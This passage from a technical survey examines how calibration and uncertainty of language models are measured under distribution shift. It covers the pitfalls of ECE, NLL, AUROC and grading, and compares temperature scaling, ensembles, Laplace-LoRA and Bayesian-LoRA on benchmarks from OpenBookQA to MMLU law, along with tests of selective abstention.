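ECE can change under a shift even if a model's confidence stays the same. Suppose Models A and C were each right on 9 of 10 ID inputs, with the same confidences as on the shifted inputs. On the ID data, Model A's ECE was 0 and Model C's was 0.30. After the shift, Model A's is 0.30 and Model C's is 0. Model C now looks well calibrated only because its accuracy fell. A change in ECE is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports accuracy and average confidence.

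The Brier score can also get worse when the task becomes harder, even if the model remains perfectly calibrated. Its uncertainty component rises from 0.09 at 90% accuracy to 0.24 at 60%.

Calibration also depends on which inputs researchers average over. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) notes that a model can be calibrated on a whole benchmark but badly miscalibrated on one of its topics. Similarly, a model can appear calibrated on a mixture of ID and OOD data if it is underconfident on one part and overconfident on the other.

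The choice of bins can also hide calibration errors. Suppose a model gives half of its answers a confidence of 0.95 and the other half 0.75, and 85% of each half are right. With a separate bin for each half, ECE is 0.10. With one bin for both, the average confidence is 0.85, which matches the accuracy, so ECE is 0.

Small test sets push ECE upwards, because random differences between confidence and accuracy count as errors in either direction. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) shows that the binned estimate is on average above the true value and that the excess shrinks as the test set grows. For a perfectly calibrated model, the expected gap in a bin of n_b answers with accuracy p is about

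√(2/π) · √(p(1 − p) / n_b)

With 200 answers in ten equal bins and accuracies near 0.8, sampling noise alone gives a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of about 0.07. With 20,000 answers, the ECE is about 0.007. A researcher who compares a large ID test set with a small OOD one could therefore see ECE rise even though calibration hasn't changed. Comparing the OOD set with random ID samples of the same size, using the same bins, removes most of this problem. Using few bins also helps. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), the bias fades with more data only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of answers.

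Bins work especially badly for confidence that a model states in its reply. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six large models for a confidence between 0 and 100. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies, which leaves most bins nearly empty. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers, and only 79% of those were right. After adjustment for task difficulty, every model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the scale from 0 to 100. A comparison between ID and OOD data should therefore use the same scale for both.

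NLL needs no bins, but a few confident errors can dominate it. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 90 right. Its NLL is 0.33 and its Brier score is 0.09. If one of the wrong answers had a confidence of 0.999999 instead, NLL would rise by about 35% and the Brier score by about 2%. This sensitivity is useful where a confident error would be disastrous. In other settings it is a drawback, because a handful of mislabelled OOD examples can determine which method appears best.

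AUROC doesn't measure how many answers are wrong. A model that makes 5 errors when it answers all 100 inputs can have a lower AUROC than one that makes 40. Under a shift, AUROC can stay the same while accuracy falls sharply.

The area under the risk-coverage curve takes accuracy into account, but it gives great weight to the most confident errors. If one of ten answers is wrong and has the highest confidence, the average risk over the ten possible coverages is 0.29. Moving the wrong answer to second place lowers the average by 0.10, while moving it from fifth place to sixth lowers it by only 0.02. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the accepted errors by all inputs, including those the model declines to answer. Moving the wrong answer down one place then always lowers the average by 0.01.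 On five of the paper's six datasets, this change substantially altered the ranking of 13 confidence methods.

### Thresholds that stop working

None of these averages shows whether a particular confidence threshold still works on shifted inputs. If Model A was right on 90% of ID inputs, an operator might accept every answer with a confidence of 0.9 and promise 90% accuracy. On the shifted inputs, only 60% of the answers accepted under the same rule are correct.

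Formal guarantees fail in the same way when their assumptions don't hold. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) used equal shares of easy, medium and hard science questions to choose thresholds that should keep the error rate among answered questions below 10%, with 95% certainty. They then raised the share of hard questions to half. The error rate of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, exceeded 10% in 47% of the trials, but it averaged 9.9%, so many of the failures must have been slight. The team had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they used another model's confidence instead, the error rate exceeded 10% in 31% of the trials.

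A threshold set on one dataset can also be too strict for another. When Salem and colleagues applied a threshold from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, to the science questions, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 29% of them, compared with about 70% when the threshold was set on the science questions. The two other models answered none. Setting a new threshold requires labelled data from the new source. Even if a model makes no errors, it takes at least 29 answers to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 10%, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

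In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) set thresholds for 19 uncertainty estimation methods to catch a chosen share of wrong answers to trivia questions, then measured the gap between that target and the share actually caught. For a method that asks Llama-3-8B whether its own answer is true, the average gap was 3.5 percentage points when the threshold was chosen using other trivia questions and 25.5 when it was chosen using school mathematics problems. For semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, the gap rose only from 3.5 to 7.3 points. AUROC can't show this difference because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

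### One confidence for each answer

All of these measures need a single confidence score for each answer. In extractive question answering, Kamath and colleagues use the softmax probability of the most probable span, which can be too low when several spans are acceptable. If a model gives "monsoon trough" and "the monsoon trough" a probability of 0.45 each, its confidence is 0.45, although either answer would earn full marks.

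For a multiple-choice question, Salem and colleagues use the probability of the selected option. The wording around the answer can affect such probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) therefore compares stated confidence with token probabilities read in different contexts, such as after "Answer:" or "Guess:", while keeping the answers the same. A study of shift should choose this wording before testing and keep it constant, or the effect of a prompt change may be mistaken for an effect of the data.

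A free-text answer can express the same fact in many ways, so the probability of its exact wording is a poor guide to whether the fact is right. Matta and colleagues compare three alternatives:

- The model states a probability that its answer is correct.
- The model judges whether its answer is true, and the confidence is P(True) / [P(True) + P(False)].
- The model answers 16 times, and the confidence is the share of answers with the same meaning as the one being scored.

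On short factual questions, agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.83 for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The two other methods, which gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 1, scored 0.56 and 0.60.

However, agreement does not reveal errors that a model repeats. If a model gives the same wrong answer 16 times, its confidence is 1. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most current methods measure a model's consistency, not its correctness, and so miss such errors. They also found that methods differ in which answers they mark as most uncertain. For a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, they compared the 10% of answers that semantic entropy marked as most uncertain with the 10% that the true-or-false method marked. About 15% of the answers in one group were also in the other, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

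Some of these scores, including semantic entropy, are not probabilities. Researchers can calculate AUROC and a risk-coverage curve from them directly, but must use labelled data to convert them to probabilities before calculating ECE, the Brier score or NLL.

### Errors in grading

A measure of uncertainty quality is unreliable if the labels that mark answers right or wrong are unreliable. For example, exact-match grading counts many of XLNet's nearly correct answers to the New York Times questions as errors.

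Random grading errors bring AUROC closer to 0.5. Let α be the share of answers graded right that are really wrong, and β the share of answers graded wrong that are really right. If the errors are unrelated to confidence,

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − α − β) · (true AUROC − 0.5)

When α and β are both 0.1, a method with a true AUROC of 0.92 has a measured AUROC of 0.84, and one with a true AUROC of 0.69 has a measured AUROC of 0.65, so the gap between them shrinks but their ranking stays the same.

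Grading errors that are related to confidence can change how uncertainty methods rank. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show that answer length has this effect. The probability of a whole answer falls with each added word, so methods based on it treat long answers as uncertain. Some word-overlap scores also mark long answers as wrong, even when they contain the right fact, which makes those methods look better than they are. Length alone, used as a measure of uncertainty, did well under several such scores but came last when language models graded the answers. Language models also agreed most closely with human graders in a comparison on 450 answers.

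Grades from a language model still need to be checked. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of the 61 that graded answers automatically, only 14 compared the grades with human judgements. They then collected human grades for answers to factual questions and compared seven uncertainty methods. On trivia questions, Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence was the best method, with an AUROC of 0.92. Automatic graders that agreed well with humans lowered this to 0.81 on average, and mediocre ones lowered it to 0.70. Each comparison used only about 100 answers, so small differences mean little, but graders of similar overall quality still ranked the methods quite differently. Ilia and Aziz conclude that researchers should check both whether a grader agrees with people and whether it preserves the ranking of uncertainty methods.

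*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) suggests averaging over several graders and instructions, or using tasks that can be checked exactly, such as writing code.

The grader may also make more errors on the OOD data than on the ID data. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time on both datasets. If the grader rejects a tenth of the correct OOD answers because their style is unfamiliar, measured OOD accuracy falls to 72% and measured ECE rises to 0.08, although the true ECE is still 0. Human grades for a sample from each dataset would reveal the error.

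### Texts with several labels

ECE needs further changes when a text can have several labels at once, as when a news article is about both trade and elections. For any one label, most texts are negative, and these easy cases can keep ECE low even when the model is poorly calibrated on the few texts it marks as positive.

Suppose a model checks 1,000 articles for a rare topic. It correctly gives 992 of them a probability of 0 and gives the other eight a probability of 0.9, although only four of those eight are about the topic. Half of the positive predictions are therefore wrong, which matters to a user who relies on them, but ECE for this label is only (8 / 1,000) · |0.5 − 0.9| = 0.0032.

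*How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* (Henning, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested the usual ways of forming bins for ECE on news articles with 103 possible topics and medical notes with 8,930 possible codes. With bins of equal width, 73% of the non-empty bins for the news data held ten examples or fewer. Bins with equal numbers of examples are no better. Nearly all of them contain only probabilities close to 0, and the positive predictions share one wide bin, so ECE mainly reflects how common a label is.

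They bin positive and negative predictions separately and give every bin the same weight. In the example above, this produces one bin with a gap of 0 and one with a gap of 0.4, for an error of 0.2. The classifier's overall error is the average over labels. On the news data, training BERT with focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples, lowered this error from 7.8 to 5.4 percentage points and slightly improved macro F1. Repeating examples of rare labels during training also improved macro F1 but raised the error to 9.4 points.

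Henning and colleagues did not test their measure on shifted data. A change in how often a label occurs would affect it less than it would affect ordinary ECE, because the weight of the positive predictions doesn't depend on their number. But a rare label may have only a few positive predictions in an OOD test set, and an estimate from eight articles is imprecise however they are binned.

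## Measuring calibration under small and large shifts

A calibration test under shift measures whether confidence that fits the ID data also fits data from other sources. Researchers test at several distances, because a method may work on similar text and fail on text that is further away. The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the ID data into a training set, a development set and a test set.
2. Train the model on the training set. Use the development set to choose everything else, including when to stop training and any setting that adjusts the confidence.
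3. Freeze the model and all of these settings.
4. Test on the ID test set and on OOD sets at increasing distances. Record accuracy, average confidence, ECE and NLL for each.
5. Repeat the whole process with different random seeds, because two training runs can differ in calibration even when their accuracy is the same.

The OOD labels are only for scoring. If researchers tuned a setting on them, they would measure how well they can recalibrate a model for a shift they already know about. An operator usually has no such labels when a new kind of text starts arriving.

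ECE is given here in percentage points, so an ECE of 16.1 is 0.161 on the scale used above.

### Methods for adjusting confidence

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(zₙ / T)]

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. For the sentiment classifier with scores of 2 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.88 to 0.73. The order of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. Researchers usually choose the temperature that gives the lowest NLL on the development set. That temperature then applies to every input, however unfamiliar.

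A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several copies of a model, each trained from a different random starting point. If two copies give an answer a probability of 0.95 and a third gives it 0.20, the ensemble's confidence is 0.70. The method works if the copies agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. A checkpoint ensemble takes less compute to train because it averages versions saved at different points in a single training run.

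Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. All units are normally on during testing, but Monte Carlo dropout, which Tran and colleagues tested on NaLUE, still switches off a random share. It needs only one trained model, but that model has to run several times for each answer, and the results are averaged.

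The Laplace approximation replaces a model's single set of parameters with a distribution over plausible sets. This is expensive for a large model, so Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, apply it only to the parameters that LoRA adds. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

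W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 8, B and A together contain about 65,500 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. The Laplace approximation then works as follows:

1. Fine-tune B and A in the usual way. Call the resulting parameters θ.
2. Approximate the plausible parameters by a normal distribution centred on θ, with covariance Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹. F is large for parameters that strongly affect the predictions on the training data, so these parameters get a small variance. The number λ limits the variance of the others.
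3. For a new input x, calculate how much the logits would vary: Λ(x) = J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ. Here J(x) contains the rate at which each logit changes with each parameter.
4. Draw many sets of logits from a normal distribution with covariance Λ(x), centred on the model's original logits. Apply the softmax to each set and average the probabilities.

Averaging lowers confidence when the logits vary a lot. With two classes, a gap of 4 between the logits gives a confidence of 0.98. If the gap is equally likely to be 1 or 7, the average confidence is 0.87. Because Λ depends on x, the method can lower confidence more for unfamiliar inputs, which a fixed temperature can't do.

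Even with LoRA, the 7-billion-parameter model in these experiments has about 6 million trainable parameters. Storing the full matrix Σ would be impractical, so Yang and colleagues use a compressed approximation, which increases training memory by about 1% to 5%. They can also choose λ from the training data alone, which helps when there are too few examples to set some aside.

### Results from 2019 to 2022

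In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared several of these methods on images, text and advertising data. For text, they trained a small LSTM on posts from ten of the 20 Newsgroups, a set of online discussion groups. They used posts from the other ten groups as shifted data and sentences from the One Billion Word Benchmark, an unrelated collection, as far-OOD data.

All of the shifted posts belonged to classes absent from training, so every prediction on them was wrong and ECE would have equalled the average confidence. The team instead compared the entropy of the predictions, and mixed ID and OOD texts to see how accuracy rose with confidence. An ensemble of ten models did best and was the only method whose entropy was consistently higher on the held-out groups. Temperature scaling hardly raised uncertainty on them. Using dropout only before the last layer gave worse results than no adjustment.

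The same work concludes more broadly that temperature scaling calibrates a model well on ID data but loses much of its benefit as the shift grows. This evidence comes from images and advertising data, not from text. The image tests used 16 types of distortion, such as blurring, each at five strengths, which gives an ordered scale of shift. Text has no comparable scale, so calling one text dataset a larger shift than another is partly a matter of judgement.

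Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, tested temperature scaling on text with known labels. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks and fitted the temperature on ID development data. They then tested the models on a second dataset for each task:

- For NLI, they trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI.
- For paraphrase detection, they trained on pairs of questions from Quora and tested on pairs of tweets.
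- For commonsense reasoning, they trained on SWAG, where a model picks the most plausible of four continuations. They tested on HellaSWAG, a version designed to be hard for pretrained models.

The table shows RoBERTa's results, averaged over five training runs. The last column gives the temperature that would have suited each dataset best. The OOD temperatures come from OOD labels, so they are useful only for diagnosis.

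| Data (ID; OOD) | Accuracy (ID; OOD) | OOD ECE before scaling | OOD ECE after scaling | Best temperature (ID; OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI; MNLI | 91.23; 78.79 | 3.62 | 1.46 | 1.16; 1.25 |
| Quora; Twitter | 91.11; 86.72 | 9.55 | 7.86 | 1.39; 2.79 |
| SWAG; HellaSWAG | 82.45; 41.68 | 11.93 | 11.22 | 1.10; 2.77 |

On the ID data, temperature scaling reduced ECE to below 1 for all three tasks. On the OOD data, it worked well only for MNLI, where the temperature fitted on SNLI was close to the best one. The best temperatures for the other two OOD sets were at least twice as high as those fitted on the ID data. For BERT, the temperature fitted on SWAG was 0.99, which makes the model slightly more confident, so scaling raised ECE on HellaSWAG from 12.62 to 12.83.

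A large drop in accuracy did not always mean a large calibration error. RoBERTa lost 12 points of accuracy on MNLI and 4 on the tweets, but its ECE before scaling was more than twice as high on the tweets as on MNLI.

Desai and Durrett also tried label smoothing, which lowered RoBERTa's ECE on HellaSWAG from 11.93 to 2.14 without temperature scaling but raised it on SWAG from 1.76 to 8.81. Smoothing probably made the model less confident on both datasets, which improved calibration only on HellaSWAG, the harder one. An operator can't choose the right amount of smoothing in advance without knowing how far accuracy will fall.

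Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022), in *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, compared eight LSTM and BERT models in three languages, using training sets of different sizes. Each language had its own task and OOD set:

- In English, models identified what users wanted from a voice assistant. The OOD set contained 1,000 requests that fitted none of the known intents.
- In Danish, they found names in news articles. The OOD set contained 109 tweets.
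- In Finnish, they labelled each word's part of speech. The OOD set contained 2,122 sentences from hospital records, forums, tweets and poetry.

The team considered the division into near-OOD and far-OOD somewhat arbitrary for language, so they checked the data directly. They had drawn their smaller training sets to preserve the sentence lengths and class frequencies of the full sets, and had verified that the samples resembled the originals. They then used a similar check to show that the OOD sets did differ from the training data.

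Pretrained models and ensembles did best overall, and BERT models generally had lower calibration errors than LSTMs. More training data sometimes made the uncertainty estimates on OOD data worse. The team also built a set of labels for each prediction, adding the most probable first until their probabilities reached 95%, and checked whether it contained the correct label. It almost always did, but for many of the LSTMs this was only because the set was large. The English OOD set can't test calibration, because none of its requests has a correct label among the known intents. The 109 Danish tweets give only a rough estimate of calibration.

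### From science questions to law exams

Yang and colleagues applied the procedure to a larger model. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, an open model from 2023, on OpenBookQA, which has about 5,000 multiple-choice science questions in its training set. They measured the model's confidence as the softmax probability of the letter it chose.

The smaller shift uses two other sets of science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. The larger shift uses MMLU exam questions in computer science, engineering, law and health. The law set combines international law, jurisprudence and professional law, while the engineering set contains only electrical engineering.

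The first comparison used no development set. The team stopped training after 5,000 steps, or about four passes through the data, and chose λ using the training data.

| Test set | Accuracy (%), plain | ECE, plain | ECE, Laplace | Reduction (points) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (ID) | 78.7 | 16.1 | 6.4 | 9.7 | 60% |
| ARC-Challenge | 67.9 | 22.2 | 8.8 | 13.4 | 60% |
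| ARC-Easy | 77.7 | 15.8 | 6.2 | 9.6 | 61% |
| Computer science | 42.0 | 34.2 | 15.8 | 18.4 | 54% |
| Health | 48.3 | 34.2 | 17.9 | 16.3 | 48% |
| Engineering | 41.2 | 38.4 | 25.5 | 12.9 | 34% |
| Law | 37.4 | 35.2 | 24.7 | 10.5 | 30% |

The Laplace approximation removed about 60% of the calibration error on OpenBookQA and under the smaller shifts, but only 30% on law. The error on law was much larger to begin with, so the reduction there was still slightly larger in percentage points than on OpenBookQA.

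Ensembling and Monte Carlo dropout helped less. On law, an ensemble of three fine-tuned models had an ECE of 32.7, and Monte Carlo dropout had 34.2. On OpenBookQA, their ECEs were 13.3 and 15.0. The ensemble may have been weak because all three copies started from the same pretrained model and so made similar mistakes.

On the MMLU questions, the plain model's NLL was worse than it would have been if the model had given every option an equal probability. Equal probabilities over four options give an NLL of ln 4, or about 1.39. The plain model's NLL was between 1.90 and 2.19 on the four subjects, although its accuracy was well above the 25% expected from guessing. With the Laplace approximation, NLL fell to 1.35 on computer science but was still above 1.39 on health (1.50), engineering (1.58) and law (1.74).

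The Laplace results on the six shifted sets warrant some caution because they probably come from a single run. Their reported standard deviation is 0.0 on all six sets, while the plain model's ECE has a standard deviation of up to 3.1.

### How much is shift and how much is difficulty

Accuracy falls from 78.7% on OpenBookQA to 37.4% on law. Some of this drop must come from harder questions, since professional law exams are difficult even for people who have studied law. Calderon and colleagues' method can separate the effect of harder questions from the effect of the shift, but it requires a model trained on the target data. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on each ARC dataset, so the calculation is possible for the smaller shifts.

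| Test set | Accuracy of OpenBookQA-trained model | Accuracy of model trained on the target | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 67.9 | 66.3 | 10.8 | −1.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.7 | 84.7 | 1.0 | 7.0 |

The accuracy drop on ARC-Challenge seems to come entirely from difficulty, because a model trained on that dataset did no better. Accuracy hardly fell on ARC-Easy, but only because its questions are easier, and a model trained on them scored 7 points higher. The models trained on the two ARC datasets had less training data than OpenBookQA provides, so the effect of the shift could be larger than measured here.

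A model can be worse calibrated with no shift than another model is after one. On ARC-Challenge, the model trained on ARC-Challenge had an ECE of 31.0, compared with 22.2 for the model trained on OpenBookQA. The ARC-Challenge model had only about 1,100 training questions and saw each about 18 times in 5,000 steps, which probably made it overconfident. On ARC-Easy, the model trained on ARC-Easy had the lower ECE, 13.4 compared with 15.8.

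There is no score for a model trained on law questions, so the 41-point drop can't be divided this way. Testing the original LLaMA2-7B on the same questions would help. If it also scored about 37%, training on OpenBookQA would not be the cause of the low accuracy.

Difficulty also affects how large ECE can become. A model that is 100% confident in every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate, which would be 21.3 on OpenBookQA and 62.6 on law. The plain model's ECE is 76% of this figure on OpenBookQA but only 56% on law. Much of the rise in ECE from 16.1 to 35.2 may therefore come from more errors rather than greater overconfidence about each one.

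With the Laplace approximation, the pattern reverses. ECE is 30% of the error rate on OpenBookQA and 39% on law, so its correction is less complete on law even after allowing for the higher error rate there.

The plain model's confidence falls on law, but by less than its accuracy. If the model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That gives about 95% on OpenBookQA and 73% on law. Confidence would then have fallen by 22 points while accuracy fell by 41.

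### Choosing the checkpoint on development data

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with 20% of the OpenBookQA training data set aside for development. They used this data to choose the most accurate checkpoint, or saved version of the model, and to fit the temperature and λ. The table gives ECE for their methods and for Bayesian-LoRA, a later method described below.

| Test set | Plain | Temperature scaling | Last-layer Laplace | Full Laplace | Bayesian-LoRA |
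|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (ID) | 9.8 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 12.2 | 9.4 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.6 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Computer science | 22.0 | 16.4 | 12.6 | 14.5 | 11.1 |
| Health | 23.2 | 17.4 | 15.3 | 17.6 | 12.9 |
| Engineering | 20.7 | 16.1 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 20.4 |
| Law | 28.4 | 22.7 | 15.7 | 23.9 | 16.5 |

With the new checkpoint, the plain model's ECE on engineering fell from 38.4 in the first test to 20.7, while its accuracy on OpenBookQA was only one point lower. This is a bigger improvement than the Laplace approximation achieved on engineering in the first test. A new method can therefore look much better than it is if researchers compare it with a model that has trained for too long.

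Full Laplace, which covers all of the LoRA parameters, was best on OpenBookQA and both ARC sets. Its relative reduction in ECE fell from 64% on OpenBookQA to 16% on law. The reduction from temperature scaling fell less, from 27% to 20%. On law the two methods performed about equally well, given the standard deviation of 5.8 in the temperature-scaled result.

Last-layer Laplace applies the approximation only to the LoRA parameters in the model's output layer. It had the lowest ECE on law, at 15.7, but in the first test it scored 33.6 there, hardly better than the plain model. The main difference is how Yang and colleagues chose λ. When they fitted it to development data, the method could spread the logits as widely as the data required. They note that this spread is far larger than Bayesian reasoning would justify for the last layer, where they found little of the model's uncertainty. The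 method's success on law is therefore weak evidence that it measures that uncertainty correctly.

These results also show that ID calibration is a poor guide to choosing a method. Full Laplace has the lowest ECE on OpenBookQA, but its ECE on law is 23.9, compared with 15.7 for last-layer Laplace.

Small differences in the table mean little. The ARC-Challenge test has only 295 usable questions, so chance alone can add several points to ECE. The engineering scores are probably noisy too, because they come from a single exam subject.

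### Bayesian-LoRA

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same series of test sets, again with LLaMA2-7B. Its method learns a distribution over the matrices B and A during training, whereas the Laplace approximation adds uncertainty afterwards. A small grid of random numbers, 9 by 9 in these experiments, controls each matrix. Training favours distributions that predict the training labels well and stay close to a simple starting distribution. At test time, the model draws four versions of the matrices and averages their predictions. Compared with ordinary LoRA, training takes about 1.2 times as long, and answering with four samples takes about 2.8 times as long.

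Bayesian-LoRA has a lower ECE than temperature scaling on law (16.5 vs. 22.7) but a higher one on engineering (20.4 vs. 16.1), where its accuracy is also lower (37.5% vs. 44.4%). Its NLL on law is 1.42, which is better than full Laplace's 1.68 but no better than giving each option an equal chance.

Lin and colleagues conclude that methods applied after training work well when the test data resemble the calibration data, while methods that learn uncertainty during training are more robust to large shifts. But their comparison mixes results from two checkpoints. For plain fine-tuning and last-layer Laplace, the OpenBookQA scores match those from the checkpoint chosen on development data, while the scores on shifted data match those from the 5,000-step checkpoint. As a result, the comparison gives last-layer Laplace an ECE of 33.6 on law, instead of the 15.7 from the chosen checkpoint.

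When all scores come from the development-data checkpoint, as in the table above, last-layer Laplace has a lower ECE than Bayesian-LoRA on five of the seven test sets, including law and engineering. Bayesian-LoRA is better on computer science and health. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general advantage for learning uncertainty during training.

BLoB (2024), another method of that kind, shows the same pattern. Lin and colleagues report that its ECE is 3.8 on OpenBookQA but 25.3 on law, where temperature scaling gives a lower ECE.

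Lin and colleagues also trained with label smoothing, which may account for part of Bayesian-LoRA's improvement over the plain model. The HellaSWAG result shows that label smoothing alone can reduce ECE on hard OOD data. To measure its contribution, one could train a plain LoRA model with the same smoothing and run it on all seven test sets.

### Results with other base models

The benefit of the Laplace approximation also depends on the base model. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, another open model, on ARC-Easy and tested it on the same dataset. The approximation raised average ECE from 8.5 to 21.6, although it improved NLL from 0.75 to 0.48. The model answered 89.4% of the questions correctly, so overconfidence could account for at most 10.6 points of that ECE, and at least half of the ECE came from underconfidence. Like Model C in the earlier example, such a model could appear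 well calibrated on a harder OOD set.

Newer base models may start with smaller calibration errors. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B with ordinary LoRA, its ECE on OpenBookQA was 5.0, about half that of LLaMA2-7B at its better checkpoint. Bayesian-LoRA reduced it to 3.4. Newer models still need testing on the whole series, since a low ECE on OpenBookQA did not ensure a low ECE on law for LLaMA2-7B.

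## Testing whether a model abstains on the right questions

An overconfident model can still abstain well if its right answers have higher confidence than its wrong ones. This order goes wrong when a model is more overconfident on some questions than on others, which is likely when familiar and unfamiliar questions arrive together. A test of abstention therefore mixes the two:

1. Combine ID and OOD questions in a fixed ratio.
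2. Let the model answer every question, and record its confidence in each answer.
3. Sort the answers from the highest confidence to the lowest.
4. Find the largest share of answers, counted from the top, that is still 80% correct. This is the coverage at 80% accuracy.

### A calibrator trained on another dataset

Kamath and colleagues ran this test in 2020 with a BERT model trained on SQuAD. Each test set contained 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 from one of five other datasets: NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The model answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, 18% of the SearchQA questions, and 40% to 48% of the questions from each of the other four datasets.

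Softmax confidence ranked the mixed questions poorly. At a confidence of 0.6, the model correctly answered about 80% of SQuAD questions but only 45% of questions from the other datasets. With any single threshold, the model therefore answered too many OOD questions relative to SQuAD questions.

To correct this, the team trained a calibrator, a separate classifier that predicts whether the model's answer is right. They assumed a developer knows nothing about the OOD test questions but has 2,000 questions from a different OOD dataset. There are 20 ways to choose one of the five OOD datasets for training the calibrator and another for testing, and the main results are averages over all 20.

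The calibrator was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It used seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the predicted answer and the five highest softmax probabilities. It was trained on 1,600 SQuAD questions that the model had not trained on and 1,600 questions from the known OOD dataset. Another 400 questions from each were used to choose its settings.

| Source of confidence | Coverage at 80% accuracy (%) | Coverage at 90% accuracy (%) |
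|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 48.2 | 21.1 |
| Softmax probability, model also trained on the known OOD data | 51.8 | 22.8 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7 | 26.7 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and known OOD data | 56.1 | 29.4 |
| Average softmax probability over 30 dropout runs | 57.5 | 29.6 |
| Calibrator with dropout features, trained on SQuAD and known OOD data | 60.0 | 35.0 |
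| Perfect ranking | 74.9 | 66.6 |

The last row follows from the model's accuracy, which was 59.9% on the mixed questions. A perfect ranking puts all the correct answers first and then adds wrong ones until they make up a fifth of the answers given, so it covers 59.9 / 0.8, or 74.9%, of the questions.

The calibrator raised coverage at 80% accuracy from 48% to 56%. About two thirds of that gain needed no OOD data, since a calibrator trained on SQuAD alone reached 53.7%. Averaging over dropout runs did slightly better than the basic calibrator, but required running the model 30 times per question.

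Without passage length as a feature, the calibrator's coverage fell to 51.7%, losing more than half of its gain. Kamath and colleagues note that longer passages contain more candidate answers, but also that passage length differs greatly between datasets. The calibrator may therefore have used length partly to recognise SQuAD, so the calibrator could help less with a new source whose passages are as long as SQuAD's.

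The calibrator beat softmax confidence for every pair of datasets, but the gain varied. It was largest between TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web text as passages. NewsQA, the only other dataset not based on Wikipedia, also helped with both. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. A developer whose known OOD data differ from what users will send should expect less than the average gain.

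Grading errors also affected the results. Of 100 confident errors the team examined on TriviaQA, 62% were valid alternative answers or spans slightly different from the reference.

Low confidence was a poor sign that a question had no answer. On SQuAD 2.0, treating the calibrator's low confidence as "no answer" scored 54.0%, only about 5 points more than always abstaining.

### The ratio of ID to OOD questions

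Choosing a ratio other than half ID and half OOD questions can change the result. Suppose a model is right on 90% of ID questions and 50% of OOD questions. Without abstaining, it has an accuracy of 70% on a half-and-half mix and 86% on a mix with nine ID questions for every OOD question. To reach 80%, it therefore has to abstain on some questions in the first mix but none in the second. It can reach 80% by answering everything if at least three quarters of the questions are ID.

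Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a formula for the least abstention that any method needs. If μ is the error rate before abstention and α is the error rate allowed among the answers given,

minimum abstention = (μ − α) / (1 − α)

| ID : OOD | Accuracy without abstention | Minimum abstention for 80% accuracy | Minimum abstention for 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
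| 9 : 1 | 86% | 0% | 4.4% |
| 1 : 1 | 70% | 12.5% | 22.2% |
| 1 : 9 | 54% | 32.5% | 40.0% |

A method withholds the minimum number of answers only if every answer it withholds is wrong. In the half-and-half mix, a method whose confidence scores perfectly separated ID from OOD questions, but did not distinguish right from wrong answers within either group, would have to withhold a third of all answers to reach 80% accuracy.

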